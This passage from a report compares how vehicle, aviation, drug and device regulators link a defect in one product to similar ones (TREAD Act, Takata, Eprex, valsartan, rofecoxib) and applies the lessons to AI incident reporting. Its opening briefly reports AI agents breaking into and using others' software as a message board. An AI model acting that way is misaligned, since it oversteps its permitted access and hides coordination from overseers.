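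In both cases, agents used someone else's software as a message board. OpenAI thinks the habit behind the July break-in began when training for authorised teamwork carried over into other tasks. If the wiki agents had learned it the same way, the two incidents would have one cause, and other models with similar training would be worth checking. The Code allows a company to group similar incidents within the same reporting period, but it does not require the company to say that two separate reports may describe the same fault.

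## How do vehicle regulators decide which other products share a defect?

American regulators start with vehicles that share a basic design, before anyone has shown that they share a defect. Under a law passed in 2000, a company that recalls a vehicle abroad must tell the US regulator within five working days if an "identical or substantially similar" vehicle is on sale in the United States. Similarity depends mainly on the platform (the basic structure under a vehicle's body) rather than the part that failed. The AI laws have no equivalent. The approach would only partly work for AI, because an investigator can trace a faulty airbag part from car to car but cannot identify the part of a language model that produces a wrong dose.

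### Why companies must report foreign recalls

In August 1999, Ford offered to replace the Firestone tires on some of its Explorer sport utility vehicles in the Persian Gulf region, because the tread could separate and make drivers lose control. It made similar offers in Malaysia and Thailand in February 2000 and in Venezuela that May. Ford also sold Explorers in the United States, but it did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when it began these campaigns, and later explained that no regulation required it to. NHTSA learned of the Gulf campaign only after opening its own investigation of the tires in May 2000, according to its *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2001).

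In letters to owners, Ford blamed local driving patterns and conditions. Heat may well have made the tires more likely to fail, but many American drivers also live in hot places. Congress responded in November 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. NHTSA then wrote the detailed rule, Part 579 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and took the view that a company could not avoid reporting by claiming that conditions abroad were different.

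Besides formal recalls, the rule covers safety warnings to owners and instructions to dealers to stop selling a model. A company must also report when a foreign government notifies it in writing that a recall is needed, even if that decision is provisional.

The five days start when the company decides on the campaign or receives the government's notice. An equipment makers' association wanted them to start later, once the company had determined that it sold a similar product in the United States. NHTSA rejected this in its final rule, *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2002), because it could cause too much delay. The agency did allow for office closures. In its example, a German carmaker's Asian subsidiary receives a government notice on Thursday 1 September, and the report is due on Wednesday 14 September because of weekends, a holiday and closures in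 different countries.

The report must describe the defect, give the number of vehicles covered abroad and name every similar product sold in the United States. The company can add missing details later. Reporting is not an admission that the American product is defective. NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns* tells companies to include their reasons for not holding the same recall in the United States. The company names the related products straight away, and NHTSA decides whether to investigate them.

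### What counts as similar

A vehicle sold abroad counts as similar to an American one if it meets any one of four tests. Tires and equipment, such as child seats, have their own tests. The table summarises the definitions in Center for Auto Safety's *49 CFR Part 579* and NHTSA's reasons for them.

| Product sold abroad | When it counts as similar | NHTSA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | It has been sold in Canada or certified to Canadian safety standards | The two countries' standards are nearly identical |
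| Vehicle | NHTSA's list of foreign models approved for import matches it to a US-certified model | NHTSA has already compared the two |
| Vehicle | It was built in the United States for sale abroad | NHTSA knew of no such model that was not also sold at home |
| Vehicle | It uses the same platform as a vehicle sold in the United States | The two probably have parts in common |
| Equipment | It has at least one component or system in common with a US product, doing the same job, whatever the part numbers | The same part may fail in one use and not in another |
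| Tire | It has the same size, speed rating, load index, load range and number of plies and belts, with similar construction and materials, whatever the factory or product name | Tires sold under one name can differ inside |

NHTSA did not define "identical", because anything identical would also be substantially similar.

A platform includes most of the floorpan and some of the engine compartment. Vehicles can share a platform even if they look different and carry different brands. In a companion rule on early warnings of defects, NHTSA (2002) gave the example of the Volkswagen Golf and Beetle and the Audi A3 and TT. A Skoda sold only outside the United States may therefore count as similar to a Volkswagen sold there.

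Carmakers wanted a narrower definition for that companion rule, under which vehicles would have to share a body shell as well as a platform. This would have separated General Motors' pickup trucks from the sport utility vehicles built on the same platform. NHTSA objected that most recalls of the pickups had also covered the sport utility vehicles. This was a strong argument because NHTSA was testing the definition against defects the vehicles had actually shared. AI regulators have no comparable record of past failures. They have only experiments, in which models with the same base shared broad weaknesses more reliably than single errors.

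### The list that makers file in advance

By 1 November each year, every company that sells vehicles in the United States must send NHTSA a list of the similar models it sells, or plans to sell, abroad in the following year. The list pairs each foreign model with its American counterpart. The idea came from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, whose members included Ford, General Motors and Toyota.

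The list settles most questions of similarity before a problem arises. A carmaker can send it to its foreign subsidiaries, so that someone handling a recall in Thailand can check whether headquarters needs to tell NHTSA. The carmaker lists the vehicles it believes are similar and does not have to amend the list if its plans change during the year. The list can therefore be out of date by the time of a recall, but the duty to report depends on the definition of similarity, not on the list.

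An AI developer could make a similar list of its own chat models, compressed copies and regional versions. The contractor in the hospital example could list the twelve customers running its fine-tune. Neither could list fine-tunes made by strangers, whereas a carmaker knows which models it builds on its own platforms.

### Platform or component?

NHTSA first proposed, in 2001, to decide which vehicles shared a defect partly by the component that had failed. It pointed out that a recall usually involves one faulty part, which the maker may also have put in quite different vehicles. In NHTSA's example, a company that recalled a small car abroad because its seat-belt buckle cracked under force would have to report the recall if it used the same buckle in any vehicle it sold in the United States, even one on another platform.

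Truck makers supported the idea. Their customers choose nearly every major component, so two trucks of the same model can have different engines, brakes and axles. Carmakers mostly opposed it, and the final rule records their objections:

- **Record-keeping.** The Alliance argued that companies would need new systems to track parts worldwide. Another trade association knew of no company that tracked them in that detail, and Volkswagen pointed out that a vehicle has over 10,000 components.
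- **Little new information.** Companies already checked whether a part recalled abroad had also reached the American market, according to the Alliance.
- **No clear definition.** The Alliance asked whether an airbag inflator, the device that fills the bag with gas, would be similar to every other inflator because they do the same job, or only to those from the same factory and production lot.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, objected for the opposite reason. It wanted companies to report recalls of similar vehicles even if the American version did not contain a similar faulty part.

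NHTSA dropped the component test for vehicles and adopted the platform test as the "simplest, most productive course". It reasoned that many vehicles on the same platform would have the same parts anyway. Its estimate of the industry's yearly costs fell from under $1 million to under $200,000. It expected fewer than 500 reports a year under both versions, so the saving came mainly from simpler record-keeping.

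NHTSA acknowledged that this approach left a gap. If a company uses the same defective part for the same purpose in a foreign car and an American one, it does not have to report the foreign recall unless the two cars share a platform or meet one of the other three tests. A foreign recall for the cracked buckle in NHTSA's own example could therefore go unreported.

### When the American product lacks the faulty part

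The rule exempts a foreign recall from reporting if the faulty component does not do the same job in any substantially similar vehicle or equipment sold in the United States. NHTSA explained in 2001 that a defect is unlikely to appear in a vehicle that lacks the part responsible for it. Suppose a company recalls a car in Australia because its brake pump leaks. The company does not have to report the recall if its American cars on that platform use a different pump and no other similar American model has the faulty one.

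As first written in October 2002, the exemption applied only if the component did not do the same job in "any vehicles or equipment" sold in the country. A company might have had to search its whole American range for the pump, the kind of search NHTSA had just decided not to require. An amendment in January 2003 limited the comparison to "substantially similar" products, and FindLaw's January 2025 text has the same wording.

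| American vehicle | 2001 proposal | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same platform, same faulty part | Report | Report |
| Same platform, without the faulty part | No report | No report |
| Different platform, same faulty part | Report | No report, unless the vehicles are similar in another listed way |

A company also need not report a foreign recall if it has already reported the same defect in its American products, unless the foreign recall is broader. For example, if the foreign recall covers three model years and the American one covers only one, the company still has to report. Recalls that concern only a label are also exempt.

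The exemption for a missing part depends on knowing which part failed. The company usually knows this in a recall, but may not just after a fatal crash. Under NHTSA's companion rule, a manufacturer must report claims about deaths abroad in similar vehicles unless the claim specifically blames a part that the American product does not share. The agency would not let companies wait to report until they had identified the part, because that takes time and people may dispute the answer.

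The hospital would be in the second position. On the day of the overdose, nobody would know which step in making the model had caused it. Under NHTSA's approach to deaths abroad, related models would stay on the list until there was a specific reason to remove them, and the contractor's belief that its other customers were safe would not be enough.

### How the Takata recall grew

Airbag inflators, the part that the Alliance had used as its example, led to the largest vehicle recall in American history. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made the inflators for many car companies. Some exploded with too much force and sprayed metal fragments at drivers and passengers.

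Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered about 4,000 cars. Takata initially blamed manufacturing errors in particular batches of airbag inflators, so early recalls covered only vehicles thought to contain them. Then inflators from other batches exploded, and Toyota, Nissan and other companies began recalls too. In 2014, carmakers focused their recalls on hot, humid places such as Florida and Hawaii, where many of the failures had occurred.

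In May 2015, Takata agreed to a national recall that officials estimated would cover nearly 34 million vehicles, as Automotive Fleet's *Takata Vehicle Safety Recall Now Biggest Ever* (2015) reports. By then, investigators had linked its airbag inflators to six deaths worldwide. NHTSA later lowered its count to about 19 million vehicles from 12 manufacturers. Ford recalled another 361,692 Rangers from model years 2004 to 2006 after a reported death in a 2006 Ranger, according to Automotive Fleet.

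The recalls grew again in 2016 because investigators better understood the cause. The inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can burn too fast after years of heat and humidity break it down. NHTSA ordered a recall of all Takata frontal inflators that used the chemical without a drying agent, including those in models where none had yet exploded. The American total eventually reached about 67 million airbags, which NHTSA divided into 12 priority groups. Worldwide, the recalls covered more than 100 million vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024).

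For years, then, companies treated what was partly a shared fault as a series of batch-specific ones. Each recall was reasonable if the latest explanation was right, but every new explosion outside the suspected batches was evidence against that explanation. The platform test would not have identified the affected vehicles, because cars from 12 manufacturers had little in common except the supplier's part. NHTSA's decision to drop the component test doesn't explain the delay either, because that test concerned recalls abroad and many of the early failures happened in the United States.

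Some owners did not get their vehicles repaired even after the vehicles were identified. NHTSA noted that older vehicles have much lower repair rates than newer ones, and that companies had trouble reaching the current owners. In the same update, NHTSA reported that when two manufacturers found a new address for a vehicle, the address belonged to a new owner 73% of the time. Honda had replaced or otherwise accounted for more than 95% of its recalled inflators by September 2024, according to Claims Journal. That month, NHTSA confirmed the 28th American death, using new information from Honda about a 2018 crash. In February 2026, more than 17 years after the first recall, Fiat Chrysler was still telling owners of unrepaired cars not to drive them.

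### A recall of driving software

A software recall can reach every vehicle much faster. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the driving software in more than 3,000 vehicles because the software could let them pass stopped school buses. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it did not need to trace owners or ask them to visit a garage. It had already updated the vehicles by the time it filed the recall.

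It was harder to establish that Waymo's vehicles had stopped passing school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that they kept doing so after the company had updated the software. A mechanic who replaces an inflator removes the old one from the car, but engineers who change driving software have to test it again in many traffic situations, and may miss the one in which the fault still occurs.

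Like Waymo, a developer that serves an AI model only from its own computers can update every copy it runs, but it still has to test whether the update worked.

### The aviation test

American aviation law links a defect in one aircraft to other aircraft more directly. Under section 39.5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The type design is the set of drawings and specifications that defines an approved aircraft, engine or propeller. A directive is legally binding and usually requires an inspection, a repair or a change in how crews operate the aircraft.

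The FAA can therefore act before a second aircraft fails. In November 2018, nine days after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews of the same type how to respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down. The FAA had identified the right aircraft, but its remedy was inadequate, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

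AI models have no approved type design. The closest equivalent is a set of deployments running the same file with the same settings, such as those of the contractor's twelve customers. A test based on likelihood would be easy to apply to these deployments. It would be much harder to apply to a second contractor's fine-tune of the same base model, because nobody has defined how much a model can change before it stops being the same type.

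### How well the vehicle rules fit AI

The platform test is the vehicle test that transfers most easily to AI. A base model resembles a platform because many products start from it and a company can identify it before anyone knows the cause of a failure. As with vehicles, the test would include many products without the fault. It would also miss some that have it, such as models distilled from a faulty model but built on a different base.

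A component test would work for the parts of an AI system that engineers can separate, such as adapters, system prompts, filters and the software that runs a model. If the system prompt had caused the hospital's error, the contractor could search its records for other customers with the same prompt, much like looking up which cars contain a certain inflator.

Investigators could remove a Takata inflator, study its propellant and look for other inflators with the same design. But a model's tendency to answer "daily" may depend on many weights that also affect its other answers, so the exemption for a missing part is hard to apply to AI models. A carmaker can show that a car has a different pump, while an AI company can only show that its model passed certain tests. A component test for weights would become more realistic if researchers learned to locate such faults reliably inside a model.

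Vehicle regulators also need to be able to find the products. Carmakers know which cars they built, and owners register them, though the Takata recalls showed how quickly registration records go out of date. Developers of closed models can use customer accounts in a similar way, but nobody has to register a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

A more recent airbag case shows what happens when such records are missing. NHTSA has made an initial decision that certain inflators from a Chinese company, Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, are defective. It knows of twelve that ruptured in the United States, killing ten people and severely injuring two. Unknown importers brought the inflators into the country, probably illegally, so NHTSA cannot rely on a carmaker's records to find the rest. Investigators can identify the part by inspecting a car, but they don't know which cars to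 inspect.

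## How do drug regulators decide whether a harm belongs to one product or a whole class?

Drug regulators compare medicines that differ in one respect. If patients on one version of a drug fall ill and patients on a nearly identical version do not, the difference between the versions is probably the cause. If regulators cannot tell from the evidence which versions are harmful, they may warn about all of them until better evidence rules some out. They often have to act before anyone knows how a drug causes harm, so their work is a closer match for AI than the search for a broken airbag part is.

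Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, exists because trials before approval can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was approved in the United States in 1999 with safety data from about 5,000 patients that showed no sign of extra heart attacks. Its maker withdrew it five years later because a longer trial had found extra heart attacks. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions from companies, doctors and patients, and combine them with later trials and health records.

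They also have to work out how far a harm extends. It can sit at any of five levels.

| Level | What the affected medicines have in common | Evidence that points to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | One production run | Cases cluster around one batch number |
| Manufacturer | A factory, supplier or production process | Several brands fail, and all use the same supplier |
| Formulation | The added ingredients and the packaging | Another version of the same drug is safe |
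| Active substance | The ingredient that treats the disease | Every company's version does the same harm |
| Class | A group of related drugs | Different substances in the group do the same harm |

### Eprex: a fault in one formulation

Epoetin is a manufactured version of the hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, and kidney patients take it for anaemia. Occasionally a patient's immune system makes antibodies that attack both the drug and the natural hormone. Red cell production then almost stops, a condition called pure red cell aplasia. Doctors had linked only three cases to epoetin in its first decade, but the number rose quickly from 1998.

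Most of the new cases involved one brand. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (2004) reports 175 cases between January 1998 and April 2004 in patients taking Eprex, which Johnson & Johnson sold outside the United States. Two rival brands, Neorecormon and Epogen, had 11 and 5. A widely used brand will have more cases even if it is no more dangerous, so the paper also gives rates per patient-year (one patient treated for one year). From 2001 to 2003, the newer version of Eprex had 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years and Epogen had 0.2. Both brands contain epoetin alfa, so the active substance alone could not explain the ninetyfold difference.

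In 1998, Johnson & Johnson had replaced the human albumin in the formulation, a blood protein that kept the drug stable, with a detergent called polysorbate 80, because albumin could in theory carry infections. Chemists later found unexpected compounds in some syringes. The polysorbate had apparently drawn them out of the rubber stoppers, and in mice they strengthened the immune response to a test protein.

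*The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005) sorted the cases by version. The table covers kidney patients who injected the drug under the skin between 1989 and early 2004.

| Version of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 182 | 530,991 | 34.3 |
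| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 43,659 | 2.3 |
| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 71,630 | 1.4 |
| Albumin, syringe or vial | 10 | 598,690 | 1.7 |

Neither the polysorbate nor the rubber seems to have caused the surge in cases by itself. The syringes had used rubber stoppers since 1994 without a surge, and polysorbate in vials caused almost no cases. The injection route mattered too, since there were no cases in 871,098 patient-years among patients who received the drug only into a vein.

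The comparison between stoppers is good but not conclusive evidence. If cases had occurred at the same rate with coated stoppers as with uncoated ones, there would have been about 15 instead of one. But the coated syringes arrived later, when hospitals were already storing Eprex more carefully. The researchers, some of whom worked for Johnson & Johnson, also had to infer the container in 46 of the 182 cases from what was on sale in each country. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* describes a rival explanation, in which the new formulation was less stable and the epoetin molecules clumped together.

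Regulators acted before they had an answer. In December 2002, European authorities told doctors not to inject Eprex under the skin of kidney patients, and in 2003 the company coated the remaining stoppers. After hospitals changed how they stored, handled and gave the drug, the rate fell by 83% worldwide.

Some risk remained in 2013, when the maker told doctors about six Eprex cases at one institution in Singapore, according to *Antibody-Mediated Pure Red Cell Aplasia (PRCA) case cluster observed with subcutaneous administration* (2013) by HSA, the country's drug regulator. That December, HSA ruled out injection under the skin for kidney patients. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* describes PRCA as a rare harm of the whole class. Epoetins in general therefore carried a small risk, which was much larger with one formulation of Eprex. An investigator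 who found a single case with another brand could easily have blamed the class and overlooked the role of the Eprex syringe.

### Valsartan: from one supplier to every medicine

In June 2018, regulators learned that some valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans. The contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied many manufacturers. On 5 July, the EU began reviewing medicines made with the company's valsartan and, as a precaution, whether other medicines might be affected, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA reviewing medicines containing valsartan from Zhejiang Huahai*.

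Whether a pill contained the impurity depended on where its valsartan was made, not on its brand name. *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* reports that 16 companies in Germany recalled batches of more than 30 generic drugs. The original brand and some generics stayed on sale because their valsartan came from other factories. Recalls of valsartan from two Chinese suppliers affected about 40% of German patients on the drug, according to *Hypertension trials update*.

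Chemists then worked out how the impurity formed. Factories used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover chemical called azide. A solvent in the same mixture could break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite to make NDMA. Any factory that combined these steps might have the problem, even if it was making a different drug. The European Medicines Agency therefore widened its review, as its *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) and earlier announcements show.

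| Date | What the agency added to its reviews | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Valsartan from Zhejiang Huahai | The supplier had found NDMA |
| August 2018 | Valsartan from Zhejiang Tianyu | Tests found much lower levels there too |
| September 2018 | Four related blood-pressure drugs | Factories used the same reaction, and some batches tested positive |
| September 2019 | All human medicines with chemically made active substances | The agency wanted to apply what it had learned before other drugs failed |
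| June 2020 | Biological medicines, which come from living cells or organisms | The general review recommended it |

From September 2019, companies had to assess whether each of their medicines might contain NDMA or a related impurity, test only those at risk, and fix any that failed. Even so, companies struggled to develop sensitive enough tests, and the agency extended the final deadlines into 2023. The risk in biological medicines turned out to be low, so the last extension led to few findings.

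NDMA got into valsartan through a manufacturing fault, but the heartburn drug ranitidine itself seemed to break down into NDMA over time, and possibly also inside the body. Changing supplier would not have solved this, so the EU suspended every ranitidine medicine in 2020. An AI investigator faces a similar ambiguity when two models give the same wrong answer, because one may have learned it from its base model and the other from its fine-tuning data.

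The valsartan case also shows that checks for known problems can miss new ones. Zhejiang Huahai had changed its process in 2012, and *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* reports that the impurity was found by chance, during tests unrelated to the routine release of batches. Regulators had not thought that such impurities could form in these drugs. The danger to each patient was fairly small. By the agency's cautious estimate, if 100,000 patients had taken the highest dose of the most contaminated valsartan daily for six years, 22 more of them might have developed cancer.

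### Rofecoxib: a warning for the whole class

Rofecoxib is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), part of a large group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Older NSAIDs can cause stomach bleeding. Companies developed rofecoxib and a few similar drugs, called COX-2 inhibitors, in the hope of avoiding this. These drugs relieve pain by acting mainly on one enzyme, COX-2.

An early warning came in 2000, when a trial called VIGOR found that the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths was about twice as high in patients on rofecoxib as in patients on naproxen, an older NSAID. Researchers at Merck, which made rofecoxib, thought that naproxen had protected the heart, according to NEJM Clinician. VIGOR could not show whether naproxen was protective or rofecoxib was harmful, because none of its patients took a placebo.

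A later trial, APPROVe, did compare rofecoxib with a placebo, and again the risk was about twice as high with rofecoxib. The two groups began to differ only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not required it to (FDA, *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, 2004).

Regulators then had to decide which other painkillers to suspect. Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, reasoned as follows:

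1. In some long trials, COX-2 inhibitors had raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.
2. In large trials against two older NSAIDs, ibuprofen and diclofenac, COX-2 inhibitors had shown no clear extra risk.
3. At least some older NSAIDs therefore probably raised the risk too, although hardly anyone had compared them with a placebo for long enough to find out.

The evidence was messier than these steps suggest. In one trial, patients taking 400 mg of celecoxib a day had 2.5 times the placebo group's rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In a nearly identical trial with the same daily amount, the ratio was 1.1. A third COX-2 inhibitor, valdecoxib, had no long-term trials.

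Jenkins and Seligman also doubted the usual explanation, which blamed the drugs' selective action on COX-2. If that explanation were right, adding low-dose aspirin, which blocks the related enzyme COX-1, should have removed the extra risk, but in several studies it had not. They nevertheless recommended treating the risk as a "class effect" of all NSAIDs until long-term trials showed otherwise. They worried that if the FDA warned only about COX-2 inhibitors, patients might switch to an older drug and wrongly assume that they were safe.

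The FDA's 2005 list of NSAIDs has 3 COX-2 inhibitors and 17 older substances. The agency asked makers of prescription NSAIDs to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. It exempted aspirin because long trials had shown that the drug prevents heart attacks in some patients. Jenkins and Seligman wanted evidence of similar quality before exempting any other NSAID.

The FDA was more selective about withdrawing drugs than about adding warnings. It asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, sold as Bextra, because severe skin reactions seemed more common with it than with other COX-2 inhibitors and it had no proven advantage to offset them. The agency knew of seven deaths from these reactions. A warning leaves doctors free to prescribe a drug, so the FDA could apply one widely on incomplete evidence. Withdrawing all 20 substances would have left many people with arthritis without treatment.

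European regulators defined the affected class more narrowly. In June 2005, the European Medicines Agency (2005) ruled out COX-2 inhibitors for patients with heart disease or a past stroke, but said it was unclear whether the findings applied to older NSAIDs. That October, its scientific committee decided that the older drugs needed no further action, according to Pink Sheet's *NSAID Safety Data Merit No Further Action, EMEA Committee Says* (2005). The FDA kept its broader view and strengthened the warning for all NSAIDs except aspirin in 2015. Its advisers still disagreed about individual drugs, voting 16 to 9 that the data did not show naproxen to be substantially safer (The Hospitalist, 2015).

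Decades of use had not shown that the older NSAIDs were safe. As Jenkins and Seligman point out, heart attacks are so common that scattered reports cannot reveal a small increase. Pure red cell aplasia, by contrast, was so rare that a few dozen cases stood out. A model that tells a patient to take methotrexate daily might also stand out, but one that makes doctors' ordinary decisions slightly worse probably would not. Finding the second kind of harm would take a controlled comparison, however good the reporting system was.

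### Rules that help regulators compare products

To compare products, regulators need reports from every company that sells them. A generic drug has the same active substance as the original but usually comes from another company. In the United States, sections 314.80 and 314.98 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations give generic makers the same basic reporting duties as the original maker, including a duty to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days. Companies in the EU have 15 days to report serious reactions, and they send their reports to a shared database, EudraVigilance.

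Reports of drug harms often leave out the brand. Under ICH E2D, an international guideline on drug safety reports, if a medical journal article names only the active substance, each company that sells it should assume that the patient took its product and tell the regulator that the brand is unknown. A similar rule for AI would be easy to write. If a doctor published a dosing error by "a Llama model", every company selling a medical product built on Llama would treat the report as possibly its own.

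Companies also send EU regulators periodic reports that weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. When several companies sell the same substance in different EU countries, the European Medicines Agency can set a common date for their reports. One lead assessor then examines them together, and a committee of safety experts recommends what to do. Generic makers often don't have to submit these reports, but they must still apply the outcome, such as a new warning. A company may have to change its leaflet because of evidence from a competitor, even if its own patients have had no problems.

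No AI regulator does this for base models. If one did, the hospital's contractor, other contractors and the companies renting out the same base model would each submit what they knew, and one team would read it all. That team could notice that three fine-tunes had each made a single dosing error, a pattern no contractor could see alone. The team would also need to know which products used the base model, and publishers often leave this out.

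Biological drugs need more precise labels because different companies' versions are similar but not identical. EU law requires member states to take steps to ensure that reports identify a biological drug by brand name and batch number. Since 2017, FDA guidance has called for a four-letter suffix on the names of new biological drugs, so one later version of epoetin alfa is called epoetin alfa-epbx. A report that gave only the name "epoetin alfa" would not have shown whether the drug was Eprex or Epogen, let alone whether the stopper was coated. Similarly, a report that gives only a base model's name does not show whether the contractor's 4-bit file or the original was involved.

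### The "similar device" rule

Under Part 803 of Title 21, US medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction, even when no one has been hurt, if a repeat in the same device or a "similar device" they sell would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. They normally have 30 days to report it. FDA guidance treats devices as similar if they have the same basic design, intended use and regulatory category.

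Suppose a company sells two bedside monitors with the same alarm software, one for general wards and one for intensive care. The alarm fails on a general ward, but a nurse notices at once and the patient is fine. The company has to report the ward failure if the two monitors count as similar and the same failure in intensive care would probably kill somebody.

The contractor in the hospital example might sell its fine-tuned model in two products, a prescribing tool and a quiz for medical students. If the quiz showed a student an answer recommending daily methotrexate, nobody would be harmed. Under a similar rule for AI, the contractor would have to consider what harm the same answer could cause in the prescribing tool. The American definition might still not count the two products as similar, because their intended uses differ. An AI rule would therefore work better if it defined similarity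 by what the products share, such as a model file or a system prompt.

The rule also covers only the manufacturer's own similar devices, so an error in one contractor's product would not oblige a second contractor to do anything. It determines only whether the company must report the malfunction, and does not itself require the company to test the similar device. Even so, it would add something that AI law mostly lacks, a duty to report failures that have hurt nobody.

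### Proposals to copy drug safety reporting for AI

Several researchers have proposed reporting systems for AI based partly on those for drugs. In the most detailed comparison, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues surveyed 11 American systems, including ones for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, vehicles and computer security. They recommend compulsory reports for a short list of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. They would extend existing systems where suitable, so reports of AI failures in medical devices would go through the FDA's current channels.

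Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only from "core AI developers", who know most about how their models work. Companies that build on those models, and the people who use them, could report voluntarily. This would spare small firms but leave a gap when a fine-tuner introduces the fault, a risk that Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. Drug law, by contrast, requires a generic maker to report even though it did not invent the drug. The medical device system that they cite as a model also requires reports from hospitals. If AI regulators copied only the original developer's duty to report, the contractor's twelve customers would have to rely on the contractor to report voluntarily.

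Wei and Heim offer a partial remedy. They note that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along the supply chain, and cite MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, which has different forms for different kinds of reporter. A hospital could use one form to describe what happened to the patient, and a contractor could use another to identify the base model, the fine-tuning data and the file's hash. Officials could then match the two reports.

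Any such system would also need data on how many people use each version. Gailmard and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since ten reports are a far higher rate for a model with a thousand users than for one with a hundred million. The Eprex study could compare syringe stoppers only because the researchers had estimates of patient-years for each kind of syringe. A company that serves a closed model could count its queries by version, but nobody has that count for a downloaded model.

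Gailmard and colleagues' recommendations don't include a test for when a harm extends to other versions of a model, but the public data they argue for would help outsiders look for such links. They cite RADAR, a partnership of academic researchers and regulators that began in 1998 and identified some drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone.

### Are models too changeable for this approach?

Someone could object that drugs are far more stable than AI models. Valsartan is the same molecule whoever makes it, and the drugs in a class usually work in a similar, known way. A fine-tuned model may behave differently from its parent and produce its answers by a different internal mechanism. Huang and Cai's experiments support part of this objection, since models trained from the same base often gave way to pressure on different questions.

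The three drug cases weaken the objection, though. Epoetin is a large protein made by living cells, and small changes in production or formulation can alter its effects. GaBI Online's *Epoetin alfa and pure red cell aplasia* (2010) sums this up as "the process is the product", which also describes a fine-tuned model quite well. Investigators were still able to narrow down the Eprex problem by comparing versions that were not identical.

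In the valsartan case, regulators found other affected medicines by following a manufacturing step from one drug to another. The shared molecule was little help in identifying affected products, because the pure drug was not the source of the problem and some companies' versions did not need a recall. AI investigators could similarly trace a training dataset or a quantization program from one model to another, even if the models were built on different base models.

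The FDA also did not rely on a known mechanism for its class warning. It doubted the mechanism that others had proposed, but warned about all NSAIDs because the trials could not show which ones were safe. It treated membership of the class as a reason to suspect a drug unless good evidence cleared it, as the evidence on aspirin had. A regulator could treat a shared base model in the same way.

The objection is still partly right. The conclusions about NSAIDs came from trials with thousands of patients, and celecoxib did not change during those trials. A developer may replace a model every few weeks, so a test that clears one version soon goes out of date. A common base model is also a weaker reason to suspect that two models share a particular wrong answer than to suspect that they share a broad weakness, such as giving in to a user who insists.

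But models are much easier to test than drugs. APPROVe followed patients for up to three years. A tester could ask the base model and the fine-tune the methotrexate question a thousand times each in a day, then repeat the experiment with one thing changed. A doctor can't give the same patient both versions of a drug from the same starting point. Regulators would still need reports from hospitals, because these tests measure a model's answers, not how often a pharmacist catches the error or a patient comes to harm.

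The FDA treats warnings and withdrawals differently, and that approach would also suit AI. After the methotrexate overdose, a regulator could ask everyone known to run a model related to the hospital's to test it on drugs taken weekly, but tell only the contractor's twelve customers to stop using their models.

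## How can scattered reports be recognised as one fault?

Analysts can connect reports from different clinics only if the reporters identified the model precisely, and most AI reporting forms record little more than its name. With better records, analysts could group the reports that describe the same failure. They would then have to count them both for each variant and across all variants of a base model, because a fault that is obvious in one count may not show up in the other.

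### What reports record about the model

A useful report on the methotrexate overdose would give the model's exact version, its parent model, its numerical precision, its host, and the system prompt and filters in use. If reporters left out the precision, for example, an analyst could not tell that every failure came from a 4-bit copy.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting forms and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. AI developers told them this is not enough to fix a problem. Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. In response, the researchers built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies.

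Two older schemes are useful for comparison. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common format for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, drawn largely from news articles.

| | OECD framework | AI Incident Database | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, and how many are required | 29, of which 7 | 19, of which 7 | 17 to 30, of which 6 |
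| What it records about the system | Name and version, in one optional text box | The organisations involved and what the system does | The affected system and its version |
| Main gaps | Parent, precision, system prompt and filters | Exact version, settings and logs | Parent and precision |

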